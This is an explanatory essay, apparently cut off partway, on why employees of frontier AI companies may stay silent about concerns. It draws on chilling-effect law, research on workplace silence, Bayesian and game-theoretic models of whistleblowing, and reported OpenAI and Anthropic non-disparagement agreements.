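# Silence among employees of AI companies: how to tell fear of speaking from having no complaint

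## Why an employee with a complaint may say nothing

People who work at AI companies see how those companies build and test their systems, and outsiders mostly cannot, so journalists, legislators and the public give weight to what employees say about their employers. Few employees criticise their employer openly. Those who don't may be satisfied or may be afraid to speak, and outsiders often conclude that they are satisfied because both groups can behave in the same way.

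Suppose two engineers leave the same company in the same week, and both post a short farewell online thanking their colleagues and wishing the company well. One is sincere. The other thinks the company released a model before it finished testing, told a manager so, got a vague answer and started looking for another job. A reader couldn't tell from the posts which engineer had the complaint.

Both engineers are insiders, meaning current or former employees or contractors who have seen an AI company's work from within. The public is mostly interested in insiders at frontier AI companies, the few that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

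### Fear of a penalty that may never come

A chilling effect occurs when people hold back lawful speech because they fear a penalty, whether or not anyone would impose it. The phrase comes from American free speech law, and *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment* (Schauer, 1978) was the first comprehensive treatment of the idea. *Understanding Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2022) reconstructs Schauer's argument, in which the speaker is a rational person weighing risks. She knows that what she wants to say is lawful, but she also knows that the rules are vague, that courts make mistakes and that a defence costs money even when it succeeds. So she keeps quiet, and the public loses speech that nobody had a right to punish. The definition is limited to lawful speech because few people would regret it if fear of a penalty stopped an engineer from selling secrets to a rival.

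Even a small risk of losing a lot of money can keep someone silent. A hypothetical former employee owns shares worth $2 million and thinks there is a 5% chance that the company would take them if she criticised it. Her expected loss from speaking is 0.05 × $2 million, or $100,000, before legal fees, while any benefit would go mostly to strangers. She can reasonably stay silent even though she thinks the company would probably do nothing. If everyone in her position reasons the same way, the company never has to punish anyone, and outsiders will find no record of punishment.

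In *Arnett v. Kennedy* (1974), the US Supreme Court upheld a rule that let federal agencies dismiss staff for "such cause as will promote the efficiency of the service". Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting, objected that employees could only guess which remarks would get them fired. He thought a later victory in court would be of little use to them. He compared the rule to the sword of Damocles, which frightens the person beneath it without having to fall. He expected far more employees to say nothing than to test the rule.

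American courts have never settled how much weight to give claims of chilled speech. *Chill*, a 2026 article in the Texas Law Review, compares cases in which the Supreme Court dismissed a merely "subjective" chill with others in which it struck down laws on little more than that. The constitutional doctrine restrains governments, and an AI company is a private employer, but the psychology does not depend on who has the power to punish. A 2025 factsheet from Global Freedom of Expression, a project at Columbia University, quotes the European Court of Human Rights on possible interference "by the authorities or by private parties".

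A private employer can retaliate against an employee for raising a concern, through dismissal, demotion, a lawsuit or any other harm. Much of the threat can come from contracts. A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) forbids revealing specified information. A non-disparagement clause forbids criticising the company, even when the criticism is an opinion or relies on public information. Some AI companies have used both, and either is far more frightening when it puts at risk vested equity, meaning company shares or similar units that the employee has already earned.

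A contract clause may influence people even when nobody could enforce it. The best evidence comes from noncompetes, terms that forbid a worker to join a competitor. *The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts* (Starr, Prescott and Bishara, 2020) used nationally representative data on 11,500 people in the American labour force. Workers with a noncompete often named it as an important reason for turning down a competitor's offer, even in states that do not enforce such terms. Ignorance of the law explains part of this. *Subjective Beliefs about Contract Enforceability* (Prescott and Starr, 2024) found that employees tend to think clearly unenforceable noncompetes bind them. When the researchers told them otherwise, their beliefs shifted, but the clause still figured in their decisions.

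Workers with and without a noncompete may differ in other ways, so survey data of this kind cannot prove causation. *Clause and Effect* (Cowgill, Freiberg and Starr, 2026) reports stronger evidence from a field experiment that randomly varied the terms of about 14,000 job offers to freelance recruiters. Removing the noncompete raised moves between competing employers by 36–52%. These findings concern changing jobs rather than criticising a former employer, but workers who obey a void noncompete will probably also obey a legally doubtful clause that restricts what they say.

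Employees can also fear retaliation more than they need to. *Sounds of Silence*, a summary of Morrison and Milliken's 2000 article on silence in organisations, describes an employee who voices dissent and soon afterwards misses an expected promotion. Some colleagues decide that the dissent was the cause. The story spreads, and soon everybody believes that the company punishes critics, which may be false. Employees can therefore be afraid of a company that has never retaliated against anyone, so their fear alone is not evidence of misconduct.

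Penney thinks Schauer's account is too narrow because it treats the chilling effect as a calculation about legal harm and its result as silence. In Penney's view, people mostly conform to what they take to be the social norm, which includes saying what is expected. The worried engineer fits this view fairly well, having given a warm farewell rather than staying silent.

### The other reasons

Fear has plenty of competition as an explanation. An insider who says nothing in public may have any of these reasons, or several together:

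- No concern: an engineer thinks the company handles its risks about as well as anyone could.
- Fear: a researcher expects that one interview would end her career in the field.
- Futility: an employee watched three colleagues object to a launch date, and the date never moved.
- Loyalty: a programmer does not want to embarrass the manager who hired and trained him.
- Respect for real trade secrets: the only convincing proof of a problem is a training method that competitors would love to copy.
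- Hope of more influence from within: a team leader expects to win the next argument about testing, provided that executives still invite her to the meeting.
- Money tied to the company's success: an engineer's shares would lose value if the public believed his criticism, even if nobody punished him for it.
- Belief that someone else will speak: forty people saw the same test results, and each assumes that one of the other thirty-nine will raise the alarm.

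The reasons for silence can be hard to separate, because money can keep an employee quiet with or without fear. An engineer may say nothing because she fears the company will confiscate her shares. But if she merely hopes the shares will rise, nobody has threatened her, and she might stay quiet even if her contract let her speak freely. *Do I Hear the Whistle…?*, a paper that tries to measure employees' motives for silence, puts silence for one's own advantage in a separate category, opportunistic silence.

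An employee may also have more than one reason to stay silent. *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, 2003) reports interviews with 40 full-time employees, recruited from part-time MBA classes, about concerns they had kept from their bosses. Most of those who explained their silence gave more than one reason. The worry they raised most often was being labelled a "troublemaker" or "tattletale". According to the paper, such a label can lead colleagues to withdraw their trust and cooperation, which harms the employee's work and career. This can happen without any legal action, so the fear could remain even if a company cancelled all its NDAs. The interviewees worked in fields like consulting and finance, and they were talking about speaking to a superior, which is a smaller step than speaking to a newspaper.

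The same interviews suggest that many employees can know about a serious problem without any of them speaking up. Of the 34 interviewees who had felt unable to raise an issue, 26 suggested that colleagues knew about it and felt uncomfortable too. One woman at an internet consulting firm said, "Everybody knew there was a problem, but people didn't speak up."

### Fearful and resigned silence

Workplace researchers have concentrated on fear and futility as reasons for silence. Morrison and Milliken describe organisations whose staff come to share a belief that speaking up is dangerous, useless or both. In *Employee silence*, Pinder and Harlos (2001) distinguish quiescence, which is withholding a concern to avoid harm to oneself, from acquiescence, which is withholding it because speaking seems pointless. Van Dyne, Ang and Botero (2003), in *Conceptualizing Employee Silence and Employee Voice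 as Multidimensional Constructs*, kept this distinction but called the two kinds defensive and acquiescent silence. They added prosocial silence, in which a person keeps quiet for the good of colleagues or the organisation, for example by honouring a confidence.

The division matters because different things end each kind of silence. Psych Safety's *Employee Silence*, a summary for practitioners of Pinder and Harlos's chapter, describes fearful employees as angry, uncomfortable and well aware that things could be different. A small outside event may be enough to get them to speak. Resigned employees have come to accept their circumstances as normal, and only a large, public event gets them to speak. Pinder and Harlos had no data of their own, but they illustrate this with the Canadian military in 1998, when the first published accounts of assault and harassment prompted many more allegations.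 If they are right, a confidential hotline might get a fearful engineer to speak but have no effect on a colleague who gave up two years earlier.

A later meta-analysis, *Distinguishing voice and silence at work* (Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan, 2021), found that feeling safe relates more strongly to how much employees withhold, while expecting to make a difference relates more strongly to how much they speak up. Withholding and speaking up had only a weak negative correlation, about −0.15, so an employee who argues loudly about deadlines may still be withholding a more serious complaint.

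Van Dyne and colleagues propose that observers misread the motives behind silence more often than the motives behind speech, because silence has no content to interpret. Managers may mistake silence for consensus and success, according to Morrison and Milliken, so an executive who tells the public that staff are happy could be sincere but wrong.

### Where a concern can go

An employee with a concern can go public under her own name, but she can also take it to a manager, an internal hotline (a phone line or web form for reports), the company's board, a regulator, or a journalist. Outsiders see public statements and sometimes a journalist's article, but they rarely see complaints made through the other channels.

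Pinder and Harlos define silence as withholding an honest judgement from people who can change things. By that definition, an engineer who complains to friends every evening is still silent, while filing a detailed report with a regulator counts as speaking, even if the engineer never posts anything publicly.

An employee who seems silent to the public may already have complained inside the company. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 whistleblowers drawn at random from lists of notable cases between 1978 and 2020, across 15 industries. Half made their first report to someone inside the organisation. By their last report, more than 80% had gone to an outside party. The sample includes only people whose complaints were eventually heard, most of them well known, so it cannot show how many others complained to a manager once and stopped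 there.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of frontier AI companies signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter calling for a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. They accepted that, once such a process existed, employees should use it to raise concerns about risk before going public. As private channels improve, outside observers will see less public criticism, even if just as many employees are worried.

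Existing channels for raising concerns offer different protections. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reviewed a version of OpenAI's safety framework that invited any employee to report suspected violations through the company's Raising Concerns Policy. The paper noted that the framework guaranteed neither anonymity nor freedom from retaliation, which may deter an employee who is afraid to speak.

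### Why AI companies are a hard case

An AI researcher who thinks a model is dangerous may say nothing because her evidence usually comes from internal test results. Outsiders can't check these as a visitor might check a nurse's complaint about a filthy ward. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* stresses how much the companies know about their systems' capabilities and safeguards that nobody else does. The researcher can either reveal the evidence and break her NDA or leave it out and sound as if she is only giving an opinion. Sometimes the secrecy is justified because the details would help a competitor or an attacker.

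The conduct that worries an employee may also be legal. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives the example of a company that releases a model without following its own safety policy. This is plainly risky but may not break any existing law. The 2024 signatories complained that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that concerned them were not yet regulated. An employee in this position cannot tell in advance whether the law would protect her, and Schauer treated this sort of uncertainty as central to the chilling effect.

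Pay and the job market also give employees reasons to stay silent. Equity is a large part of pay at these companies, so a long-serving employee may have most of her savings in the firm she would be criticising. An accountant with a reputation as a troublemaker can find another firm, but a specialist in training the largest models has perhaps half a dozen possible employers, and people at all of them may know one another.

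Thirteen people signed the letter, seven of them by name. Six of those seven had already left the AI company listed beside their name. Five signatories still worked at a frontier company. Four of them, all at OpenAI, withheld their names, while Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave his. Because the signatories were volunteers, their number doesn't show how many of their colleagues agreed with them. But anyone who had searched that month for named critics among OpenAI's current staff would have missed four people worried enough to sign.

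## How much silence can tell an outsider

An insider's silence is some evidence that she has no complaint. The evidence is stronger the more likely she would have been to speak if she had one.

Call the share of insiders who have a serious concern the concern rate, c. The speaking probability, v, is the chance that an insider with such a concern voices it in public. Assume for the moment that nobody criticises the company without having a concern. Insiders who have a concern and keep it to themselves then make up c(1 − v) of the total, and insiders with no concern make up 1 − c. Every silent insider belongs to one of these groups, so for a silent insider picked at random:

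P(concern given silence) = c(1 − v) / (c(1 − v) + 1 − c)

Suppose a company has 1,000 insiders and 400 of them have a serious concern, so c is 40%. If v is 5%, 20 of the 400 speak and 380 don't. The other 600 are silent because they have nothing to complain about, so 380 of the 980 silent people, or 39%, have a concern. An outsider who already believed the figure was 40% has learned almost nothing from their silence. If v is 80%, 320 people speak and only 80 worried people stay quiet. Then 80 of the 680 silent people, or 12%, have a concern, and silence is fairly good evidence of satisfaction.

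Silence multiplies the odds that someone has a concern by 1 − v, where v is the probability that a person with a concern would speak. The odds fall by a twentieth if v is 5% and by four-fifths if v is 80%. How much an outsider can learn from silence therefore depends on v, which outsiders can't observe.

Outsiders can count public critics, but they can't work out from that count how many insiders have a concern. The share of insiders who criticise the company is c × v, the share who have a concern multiplied by the share of those who speak, and many pairs of values give the same result. Suppose 2% of a company's insiders have criticised it in public. Perhaps 2% have a concern and all of them spoke, in which case none of the silent people has one. Or perhaps 40% have a concern and 5% of those spoke, in which case 39% of the silent people have one. The count gives a minimum of 2% for the concern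 rate but no maximum, and even a complete list of critics would not narrow that range. For the same reason, a company with twice as many public critics as its rival may have fewer worried employees, if its employees find it easier to speak.

Some people criticise an employer without having a serious concern, because they hold a grudge or have joined a competitor. If 1% of contented insiders do this and v is 5%, silence multiplies the odds of a concern by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96, compared with 0.95 if none do. Including these critics has a larger effect on how far to believe criticism. With c at 40%, about 77% of the people who criticise the company would have a serious concern, compared with 100% under the simpler assumption.

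### Two hundred people who say nothing

Outsiders usually care less about one employee's opinion than about whether something is badly wrong, and silence seems to count in the company's favour on that question. Suppose 200 employees would know of any grave problem, and each would have only a 2% chance of speaking publicly about it. If they decided independently, the chance that all of them would stay silent is 0.98^200, or about 1.8%. An outsider who heard nothing could then be fairly sure that no such problem existed, even though each employee was very reluctant to speak.

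This reasoning fails if the same thing can silence everyone. The 200 people work for one employer, may have signed the same contract and may hold the same kind of shares. Suppose a shared deterrent has a 50% chance of silencing them all, and that otherwise they decide independently as before. The chance of complete silence is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.018, or about 51%. Even if 2,000 employees knew of the problem, the chance would still be 50%.

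An outsider might start by giving the problem a 50% chance. If she could count on the employees to decide independently whether to speak, their silence should lower her estimate to below 2%. If she has to allow for the shared deterrent, and gives it a 50% chance whether or not there is a problem, her estimate should fall only to 34%. She should also raise her estimate for the deterrent to about 66%, because employees always stay silent under an effective deterrent but sometimes speak without one.

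A deterrent doesn't have to be absolute to keep everyone silent. If it cut each person's chance of speaking from 2% to 0.1%, all 200 would stay silent 82% of the time. Silence is also likely without a shared deterrent if few people know. Ten employees who each had a 2% chance of speaking would all stay silent 82% of the time too. "Somebody would have said something" is therefore a good argument about a problem that hundreds of people saw and could discuss freely, but a poor one about a test result that went to ten people.

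### When no news is good news

To argue from silence is to conclude that something is not so because nobody has reported it. Historians often use such arguments, but they also often distrust them. In 1966 the philosopher John Lange drew a fairly relaxed set of conditions for them from historians' handbooks. There should be a surviving document that does not mention the event, written by someone who meant to list events of that kind and was in a position to know about this one. Lange thought the argument could be worth making even if it was not conclusive, since requiring conclusiveness would rule out a good deal of reasonable history.

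Insiders at AI companies usually meet the condition about knowledge. The condition about intention is harder to meet, because hardly anything an employee publishes is meant to be a full list of her worries, and a farewell message certainly isn't. The argument is only as strong as the speaking probability, which here is the probability that the author would have mentioned the event if it had happened. That probability is easy to overestimate, because an event that looks momentous to a reader may have seemed routine to the person who was there, or dangerous to write down.

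The philosopher Sanford Goldberg took the everyday version of the argument as the title of an essay, *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011). Someone in Manhattan overhears that Canada has declared war on the United States and dismisses it, because the newspapers would have reported it. Bayruns García, in *How Racial Injustice Undermines News Sources and News-Based Inferences*, uses this example to set out the five conditions that Goldberg places on knowledge of this kind:

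- Some source exists that is disposed to report on such matters.
- The source reliably uncovers and publishes them.
- Enough time has passed for it to do so.
- The person has come across no such report.
- She would have come across one if the source had published it.

The news about Canada easily meets the conditions. Plenty of reporters also cover the AI industry, and an attentive reader would see their articles about trouble inside a company. But those reporters may not reliably uncover what goes on, because they depend on the very people whose silence is in question. The news may also come late, since an employee may spend months complaining to managers before she considers talking to anyone else.

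Bayruns García gives a case in which the same inference goes wrong. A white industrial worker in Detroit in the mid-1980s hears from a co-worker that the police keep stopping black drivers for no legitimate reason. He rejects this because he thinks the *Detroit Free Press* would have reported it. In the example, the claim is true, and racial injustice kept it out of the news he relied on. He reasons in the same way as the person in Manhattan, but his newspaper covers the subject less well than he thinks.

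Levy (2026), in *Social Epistemic Warrant?*, defends inferences of this kind but limits them to the broad outlines of matters that the public cares about. A reader can't dismiss a claim that scientists have slightly revised their estimate of how much the climate will warm just because she hasn't heard about it, since the media might not report so small a change. On this view, an outsider who has heard nothing can be confident that no AI company has recently lost half its research staff in a protest, but she has much less reason to be confident that none has cut short a round of safety tests. Levy also thinks that media coverage can still support these inferences despite some censorship, provided that the experts have considered the suppressed objections and found them unconvincing. That would reassure an outsider who knew that somebody competent and independent had heard the employees' complaints,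 but often nobody outside the company has.

### When silence is bad news

In 1981, however, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate papers that buyers should sometimes treat a seller's silence about quality as a sign of the worst possible quality. In a simple example, firms' products score anywhere from 0 to 100, with every score equally common, and each firm can publish its score at no cost but cannot lie about it. If buyers assumed that a silent firm had the average score of 50, every firm above 50 would publish to get a better price. Buyers would notice that only firms below 50 were silent and lower their guess to 25. Then the firms between 25 and 50 would publish as well. This would continue until no firm with a score above zero gained by keeping quiet.

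The result needs strong assumptions. The firm must know its score, be able to prove it for free, and want buyers to think well of it, and buyers must know all of this. Relaxing even one of these assumptions changes the result a great deal. Suppose buyers think there is a one-half chance that a firm has no score to publish. Firms with poor scores can then hide among those that have none, and every firm scoring below about 41 stays silent. Buyers value a silent firm at about 41, which is not much worse than average.

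Silent employees meet almost none of these conditions. An engineer with a concern could end her career by speaking, and she may be unable to prove what she knows without breaking an NDA. She also isn't hiding a bad score of her own to get a better price. Her silence therefore doesn't show that she has something terrible to reveal.

*The Epistemic Weight of Silence* models a source that would like its audience to believe something but faces constraints, such as the need to be accurate. When the source says nothing, listeners can infer that it does not believe what it would have liked to say. Two studies in the paper suggest that people do reason this way. The model fits an AI company better than its employees. A company that ran an anonymous survey and found hardly any serious concerns could publish the figures with little risk, and would look good if it did. If outsiders know that the survey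 exists and the company won't release the results, they have some reason to suspect that the results are unflattering. A worried employee who would like to speak but is afraid to is under a different constraint, so her silence does not support the same inference.

### Threats that nobody has to carry out

So far v has been a fixed number. In practice a company that has something to hide can try to lower it. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014), in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing*, built a model of this, which appeared in its published form as *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (2019). Their subject is corruption in general. With a regulator, an executive and an engineer in the main roles, the model runs as follows:

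1. The regulator commits itself to two rates: how often it will investigate after a complaint, and how often it will investigate without one.
2. The executive decides whether to break the rules, and lets the engineer know what will happen to her if there is an investigation.
3. The engineer sees what the executive did and either complains or keeps quiet. The executive doesn't find out which.
4. The regulator investigates or doesn't, at the rates it announced. If it investigates, the executive retaliates as threatened.

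Suppose the regulator investigates 90% of the time after a complaint and never without one. The executive breaks the rules and threatens to end the engineer's career if investigators turn up. Only her complaint could bring them, so she keeps quiet, no one investigates, and the executive never has to carry out his threat. The regulator has no complaints on file and no record of retaliation, just as it would if the company were honest. Chassang and Padró i Miquel call this "silent corruption" in their 2013 draft.

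Now suppose the regulator also investigates 30% of the companies it has heard nothing about. Keeping quiet no longer fully protects the engineer, and complaining raises her risk of punishment by 60 percentage points instead of 90. A harsh enough threat might still silence her, but three times in ten the executive will now have to punish her even though she kept quiet, which loses him money and goodwill.

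The higher the ratio between the two rates, the more surely an investigation points to the engineer and the smaller the threat needed to keep her quiet. Complaints therefore stop when an authority acts on every report and on nothing else. With the payoffs that Chassang and Padró i Miquel use as an illustration, intimidation is no longer worthwhile once the ratio falls below about 9.7. The regulator's best policy with those payoffs is to investigate half the companies it receives complaints about and roughly 5% of the others. Ignoring half the complaints keeps the ratio low without subjecting many honest companies to an investigation.

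Britain may have seen something like this. Until 2004 its Financial Reporting Review Panel, which examined the accounts of listed companies, acted only on complaints. It then began investigating a significant number of companies each year whether or not anyone had complained. Complaints rose from an average of 4 a year in 1999–2004 to 50 a year in 2005–2011. The person best placed to complain about a company's accounts is often its own auditor, who wants to keep the client. Once some investigations were routine, an investigation no longer implied that the auditor had complained. Chassang and Padró i Miquel call this only a suggestive anecdote, and accounting standards were changing across Europe at the same time. They also mention an earlier study of eBay, which found that 99.1% of feedback was positive. Buyers and sellers could punish each other for bad reviews, so the nearly perfect record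 was weak evidence of how well people had behaved.

The press is in a similar position to the regulator. If a newspaper writes about safety testing at an AI company only when somebody leaks, the company can infer from each article that it has a leaker, with perhaps a dozen suspects. A reporter who covers testing routinely and questions many employees makes any single source harder to identify.

Chassang and Padró i Miquel use the model to prove that the complaint rate under a single policy is compatible with any level of wrongdoing from 0% to 100%. Counting critics has the same problem, but the model is more general because it allows for malicious accusers as well as frightened ones. They also prove that a change of policy can be informative if the regulator raises both rates of investigation in the same proportion. The engineer's reasons for speaking or keeping quiet depend on the ratio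 between the two rates, which hasn't changed, so any change in the number of complaints must be due to executives behaving differently.

For example, suppose the regulator doubles its rates from 10% and 2% to 20% and 4%, and the share of companies with a complaint falls from 30% to 18%. Wrongdoing must have fallen by at least 12 percentage points, so at least 12% of companies were breaking the rules before the change and at least 12% are honest now. To make such a change easier to trust, the paper proposes randomizing how each answer is recorded, which is the idea behind the survey method called hard garbling.

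Complaint figures can mislead badly without that care about proportions. In the paper's example, a regulator investigates more often and gives accusers more cover. Complaints fall from 70% to 30%, while the share of people who are corrupt rises from zero to 30%. The original complaints were all false and came from malicious accusers, and the extra investigations hurt honest people enough that some no longer saw any point in being honest. A regulator who makes it safer to complain has to account for people who complain for bad reasons.

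### Waiting for a second accuser

Outsiders who hear from a single critic often wait to see whether anyone else will agree, which seems prudent but can affect who is willing to speak. *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2021) studies a manager who has two opportunities to break the rules, each witnessed by a different employee. An employee who accuses the manager may suffer retaliation, which is worse if the accusation fails. Some employees have a grudge against the manager or are fond of him. A convicted manager's punishment is large compared with what he gains by breaking the rules.

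Suppose a manager has two employees, and a judge will convict him only if both accuse him. He can then safely break the rules once, because one accusation can't hurt him, but he avoids doing it twice. An employee who saw him do it can work out that her colleague probably saw nothing and will probably say nothing. She is less willing to accuse the manager because she expects to fail and suffer for it. Her colleague, meanwhile, has reason to think that she saw something, and is more willing to accuse the manager out of spite because the accusation is more likely to succeed. Both effects make an accusation weaker evidence that anything happened.

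Pei and Strulovici's 2020 version of the paper considers a judge who pools all the charges and asks whether the manager is guilty of at least one. If the punishment is severe enough, the judge ends up convicting only when every witness accuses. As the number of witnesses grows, their reports taken together become less informative, even though each witness is more likely to accuse.

The remedy they examine most closely is to judge each charge separately. An employee's report about what she saw then doesn't depend on what her colleague says, which makes her accusation much more credible. Awkwardly, if the standard for conviction is 90%, a defendant who is 91% likely to be guilty of a single charge is convicted, while one who is 80% likely to have committed each of two unrelated offences goes free, although the chance that he committed at least one is 96%. Separate judgement also doesn't always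 prevent the most offences. Requiring accusations from both employees prevents more when false accusations are common or when the court will accept very few wrongful convictions. An earlier draft, *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2019), considers rewarding a person who turns out to be the only accuser. The reward makes up for the retaliation she faces, but it is expensive and invites collusion.

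This model fits complaints about a manager who bullies subordinates one at a time better than it fits complaints about an alarming test report that 200 employees have read. Each of those employees knows that the others have read it too. Agreement among several critics should count for more in that case, as long as they aren't repeating one another. Even then, the first critic may have a hard time if people refuse to believe anyone who speaks alone. She suffers the consequences of an accusation that hasn't yet succeeded, and colleagues who see this may decide not to speak up.

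### Can fear explain everything?

A sceptic can object that explaining silence by fear lets anything employees do count against the company, since criticism shows that something is wrong and silence shows that they are terrified. Earl Warren, then attorney general of California, reasoned in a similar way in February 1942, before the government interned more than 100,000 people of Japanese descent. He told a congressional committee that the absence of sabotage by Japanese Americans was an ominous sign because it suggested that they were waiting for a coordinated attack.

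The sceptic is right that silence alone cannot make a concern more likely than it seemed before. Silence multiplies the odds of a concern by 1 − v, which is never more than 1, so it either lowers the odds or leaves them unchanged. In the example with 200 employees, silence raised the chance that a deterrent existed but still lowered the chance that there was a problem. Anyone who thinks that many employees have a hidden concern needs other evidence for it.

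Such evidence is possible to collect, because fear and satisfaction lead to different results in at least four comparisons.

| Comparison | If silent insiders have no concern | If fear keeps them silent |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in public and answers under protection | About the same share report a concern | Many more report one under protection |
| Before and after a company removes a penalty for speaking | Public criticism stays about the same | Public criticism rises, including criticism of old events |
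| People with ties to the company or industry and people without | The two groups criticise about equally often | People without ties criticise more |
| Complaints inside the company and complaints outside it | Few of either | Many inside, few outside |

Protected answers would distinguish the two companies, each of which is publicly criticised by 2% of its insiders. If everyone answered honestly under protection, 2% would still criticise one company, but 40% would criticise the other. However, a worried employee who doesn't trust the protection will keep answering as if her boss were reading. The gap between public and protected criticism also doesn't prove that fear caused the silence. An employee may be willing to criticise her company in a protected survey but stay silent in public because she thinks speaking out is pointless or doesn't want to embarrass her colleagues.

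Removing a penalty is a better test of fear, because it leaves loyalty and futility mostly unchanged. At the company where 40% have a concern, raising the speaking probability from 5% to 20% would increase the share of public critics from 2% to 8%. The share wouldn't change at the company where everybody with a concern had already spoken. It also wouldn't change if employees had given up, didn't believe the penalty was gone, or feared some other penalty more. So a rise in criticism is stronger evidence for fear than the absence of a rise is against it. However, a scandal that forces a company to drop a penalty may also give people new things to complain about, which could explain a rise at that time.

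The comparison by ties might contrast researchers who still hold shares and hope to work in the industry with researchers who have sold their shares and taken up teaching. But people who leave an industry may do so because they disapprove of it. Their concern rate would then be higher, and they would criticise more even if nobody in either group was afraid. An outsider would learn more by following the same people before and after they lose a tie, or by looking at people who lost one for an unrelated reason, such as retirement.

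Internal complaints can reveal concerns that employees don't raise in public. If a company's safety hotline received forty reports in a year when no employee criticised the company publicly, general contentment would be an unlikely explanation for the public silence. But the company may have fixed the forty problems, leaving employees no reason to go public, so outsiders would also need to know how it handled the reports. An unused hotline is ambiguous too, because employees may be as afraid to use it as they are to talk to reporters.

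Each of these comparisons can mislead, but for different reasons, so they are unlikely to all mislead in the same direction. Suppose protected answers matched public ones, critics stayed rare after the penalties had gone, people with nothing to lose were as content as everyone else, and the hotline received few reports. Anyone who still believed that the employees were afraid would have to explain why their fear didn't show up in any of these comparisons when it should have.

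## What employment and exit contracts forbid

Outsiders can sometimes read the contracts an employee signed, though they can't observe how likely she is to speak if she is worried. Since 2024, leaked documents and employees' accounts have revealed terms restricting criticism at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The terms differed considerably between companies, and so did the companies' responses.

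### OpenAI's exit papers

In May 2024 several well-known safety researchers left OpenAI, and hardly anyone who had worked there would discuss why. On 17 May the journalist Kelsey Piper offered an explanation in Vox. OpenAI had been giving departing employees an agreement that forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes Piper as saying that even acknowledging the agreement would break it. Someone who had signed therefore couldn't tell a reporter why she had no comment.

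The arrangement took effect in stages, and few employees noticed the beginning of it:

1. A new employee signed joining papers that required a "general release" within 60 days of leaving. Without it she would lose her vested equity. A general release is ordinarily just a waiver of legal claims, so the phrase alarmed almost nobody.
2. When she left, OpenAI sent her the release. It turned out to include the lifetime non-disparagement clause and a duty to keep the agreement itself secret. In return for signing, she could keep equity she had already earned.
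3. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the papers expired after seven days. OpenAI resisted when the two people asked for another week or two to consult a lawyer.
4. One man refused to sign and found a lawyer anyway. OpenAI then sent him papers with a different threat, which was that he could not take part in any future sale of shares.

The threat about share sales was serious because OpenAI was a private company. Its staff couldn't sell their equity on a stock exchange and had to wait for a tender offer, when the company lets current and former employees sell. The documents that set up OpenAI's holding company gave it complete discretion over who could take part. A former employee shut out of every tender offer would still own her equity, so OpenAI could truthfully say it had taken nothing from her.

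Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had joined OpenAI in 2022, resigned in 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. He refused to sign the exit agreement, putting at risk equity that TIME puts at about $2 million and that he estimated made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. He wrote at the time that he wanted to stay free to criticise the company, although he wasn't yet sure what he would want to say. He could now give his opinion of OpenAI, but the confidentiality terms he had accepted on joining still barred him from revealing its secrets.

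OpenAI first said that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. When Piper asked whether this was a change of policy, OpenAI said only that the statement "reflects reality". Christian wrote in *OpenAI Employees Forced to Sign NDA Preventing Them From Ever Criticizing Company* that the denial seemed to contradict Kokotajlo's account of giving up his equity. But both could be true, since Kokotajlo could have given up equity that his papers said he would lose, even though OpenAI had not yet cancelled anyone's.

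The next day Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised. He wrote that the company had never clawed back vested equity, that the provision should never have been in any document, and that he hadn't known about it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

On 22 May Vox published documents that made these accounts harder to believe. Altman had signed the holding company's incorporation papers on 10 April 2023, and they contained several clauses that let OpenAI take back equity or block its sale. Kwon had signed a separation letter that stated the 60-day condition in one plain sentence. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the non-disparagement agreement. Vox asked how the clauses could have got into the incorporation papers without Altman's knowledge, and OpenAI did not answer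 directly. Altman may not have read the clauses, since chief executives sign many long documents drafted by lawyers. It is harder to see how Kwon could have missed a condition stated so plainly in a letter he signed.

Nobody has produced a case in which OpenAI took vested equity, and Altman's statement that it never did may well be true. But Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* points out that this doesn't settle whether the threat worked. Vox reported that most departing employees gave in and signed.

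In a memo to former employees on 23 May, OpenAI promised not to cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed the exit agreement, according to NBC Los Angeles. The company also said it would stop enforcing the non-disparagement terms and remove them from its standard exit papers. It apologised for not changing the language sooner.

OpenAI released former employees "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning that the company had also promised not to criticise the employee. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) describes the release as covering a majority of former staff. Employees usually negotiate mutual terms individually, so those still bound may have included some of the most senior. On tender offers, a spokesperson said that former employees had always been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they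 work", but did not promise the same to people who criticise the company. Vox called on OpenAI to make that promise too, but as of May 2024 it had not.

In July, The Washington Post reported that unnamed whistleblowers had made a separate complaint about OpenAI's agreements to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets. They alleged that the agreements made employees give up any right to the rewards that the SEC pays for information, and required them to get the company's consent before telling federal authorities anything confidential. If so, the agreements restricted reports to the government as well as public criticism. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected the right to make such reports and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms. The SEC does not normally confirm or deny that it is investigating a company, so its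 silence does not show whether it acted on the complaint.

### Anthropic's severance terms

A few weeks after the OpenAI memo, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, similarly accused Anthropic of offering at least one employee a significant sum to promise never to criticise the company or mention the promise. His evidence was private information that he couldn't share, and he declined to estimate how many people had signed. He said he knew of no case in which Anthropic had threatened anyone's vested equity.

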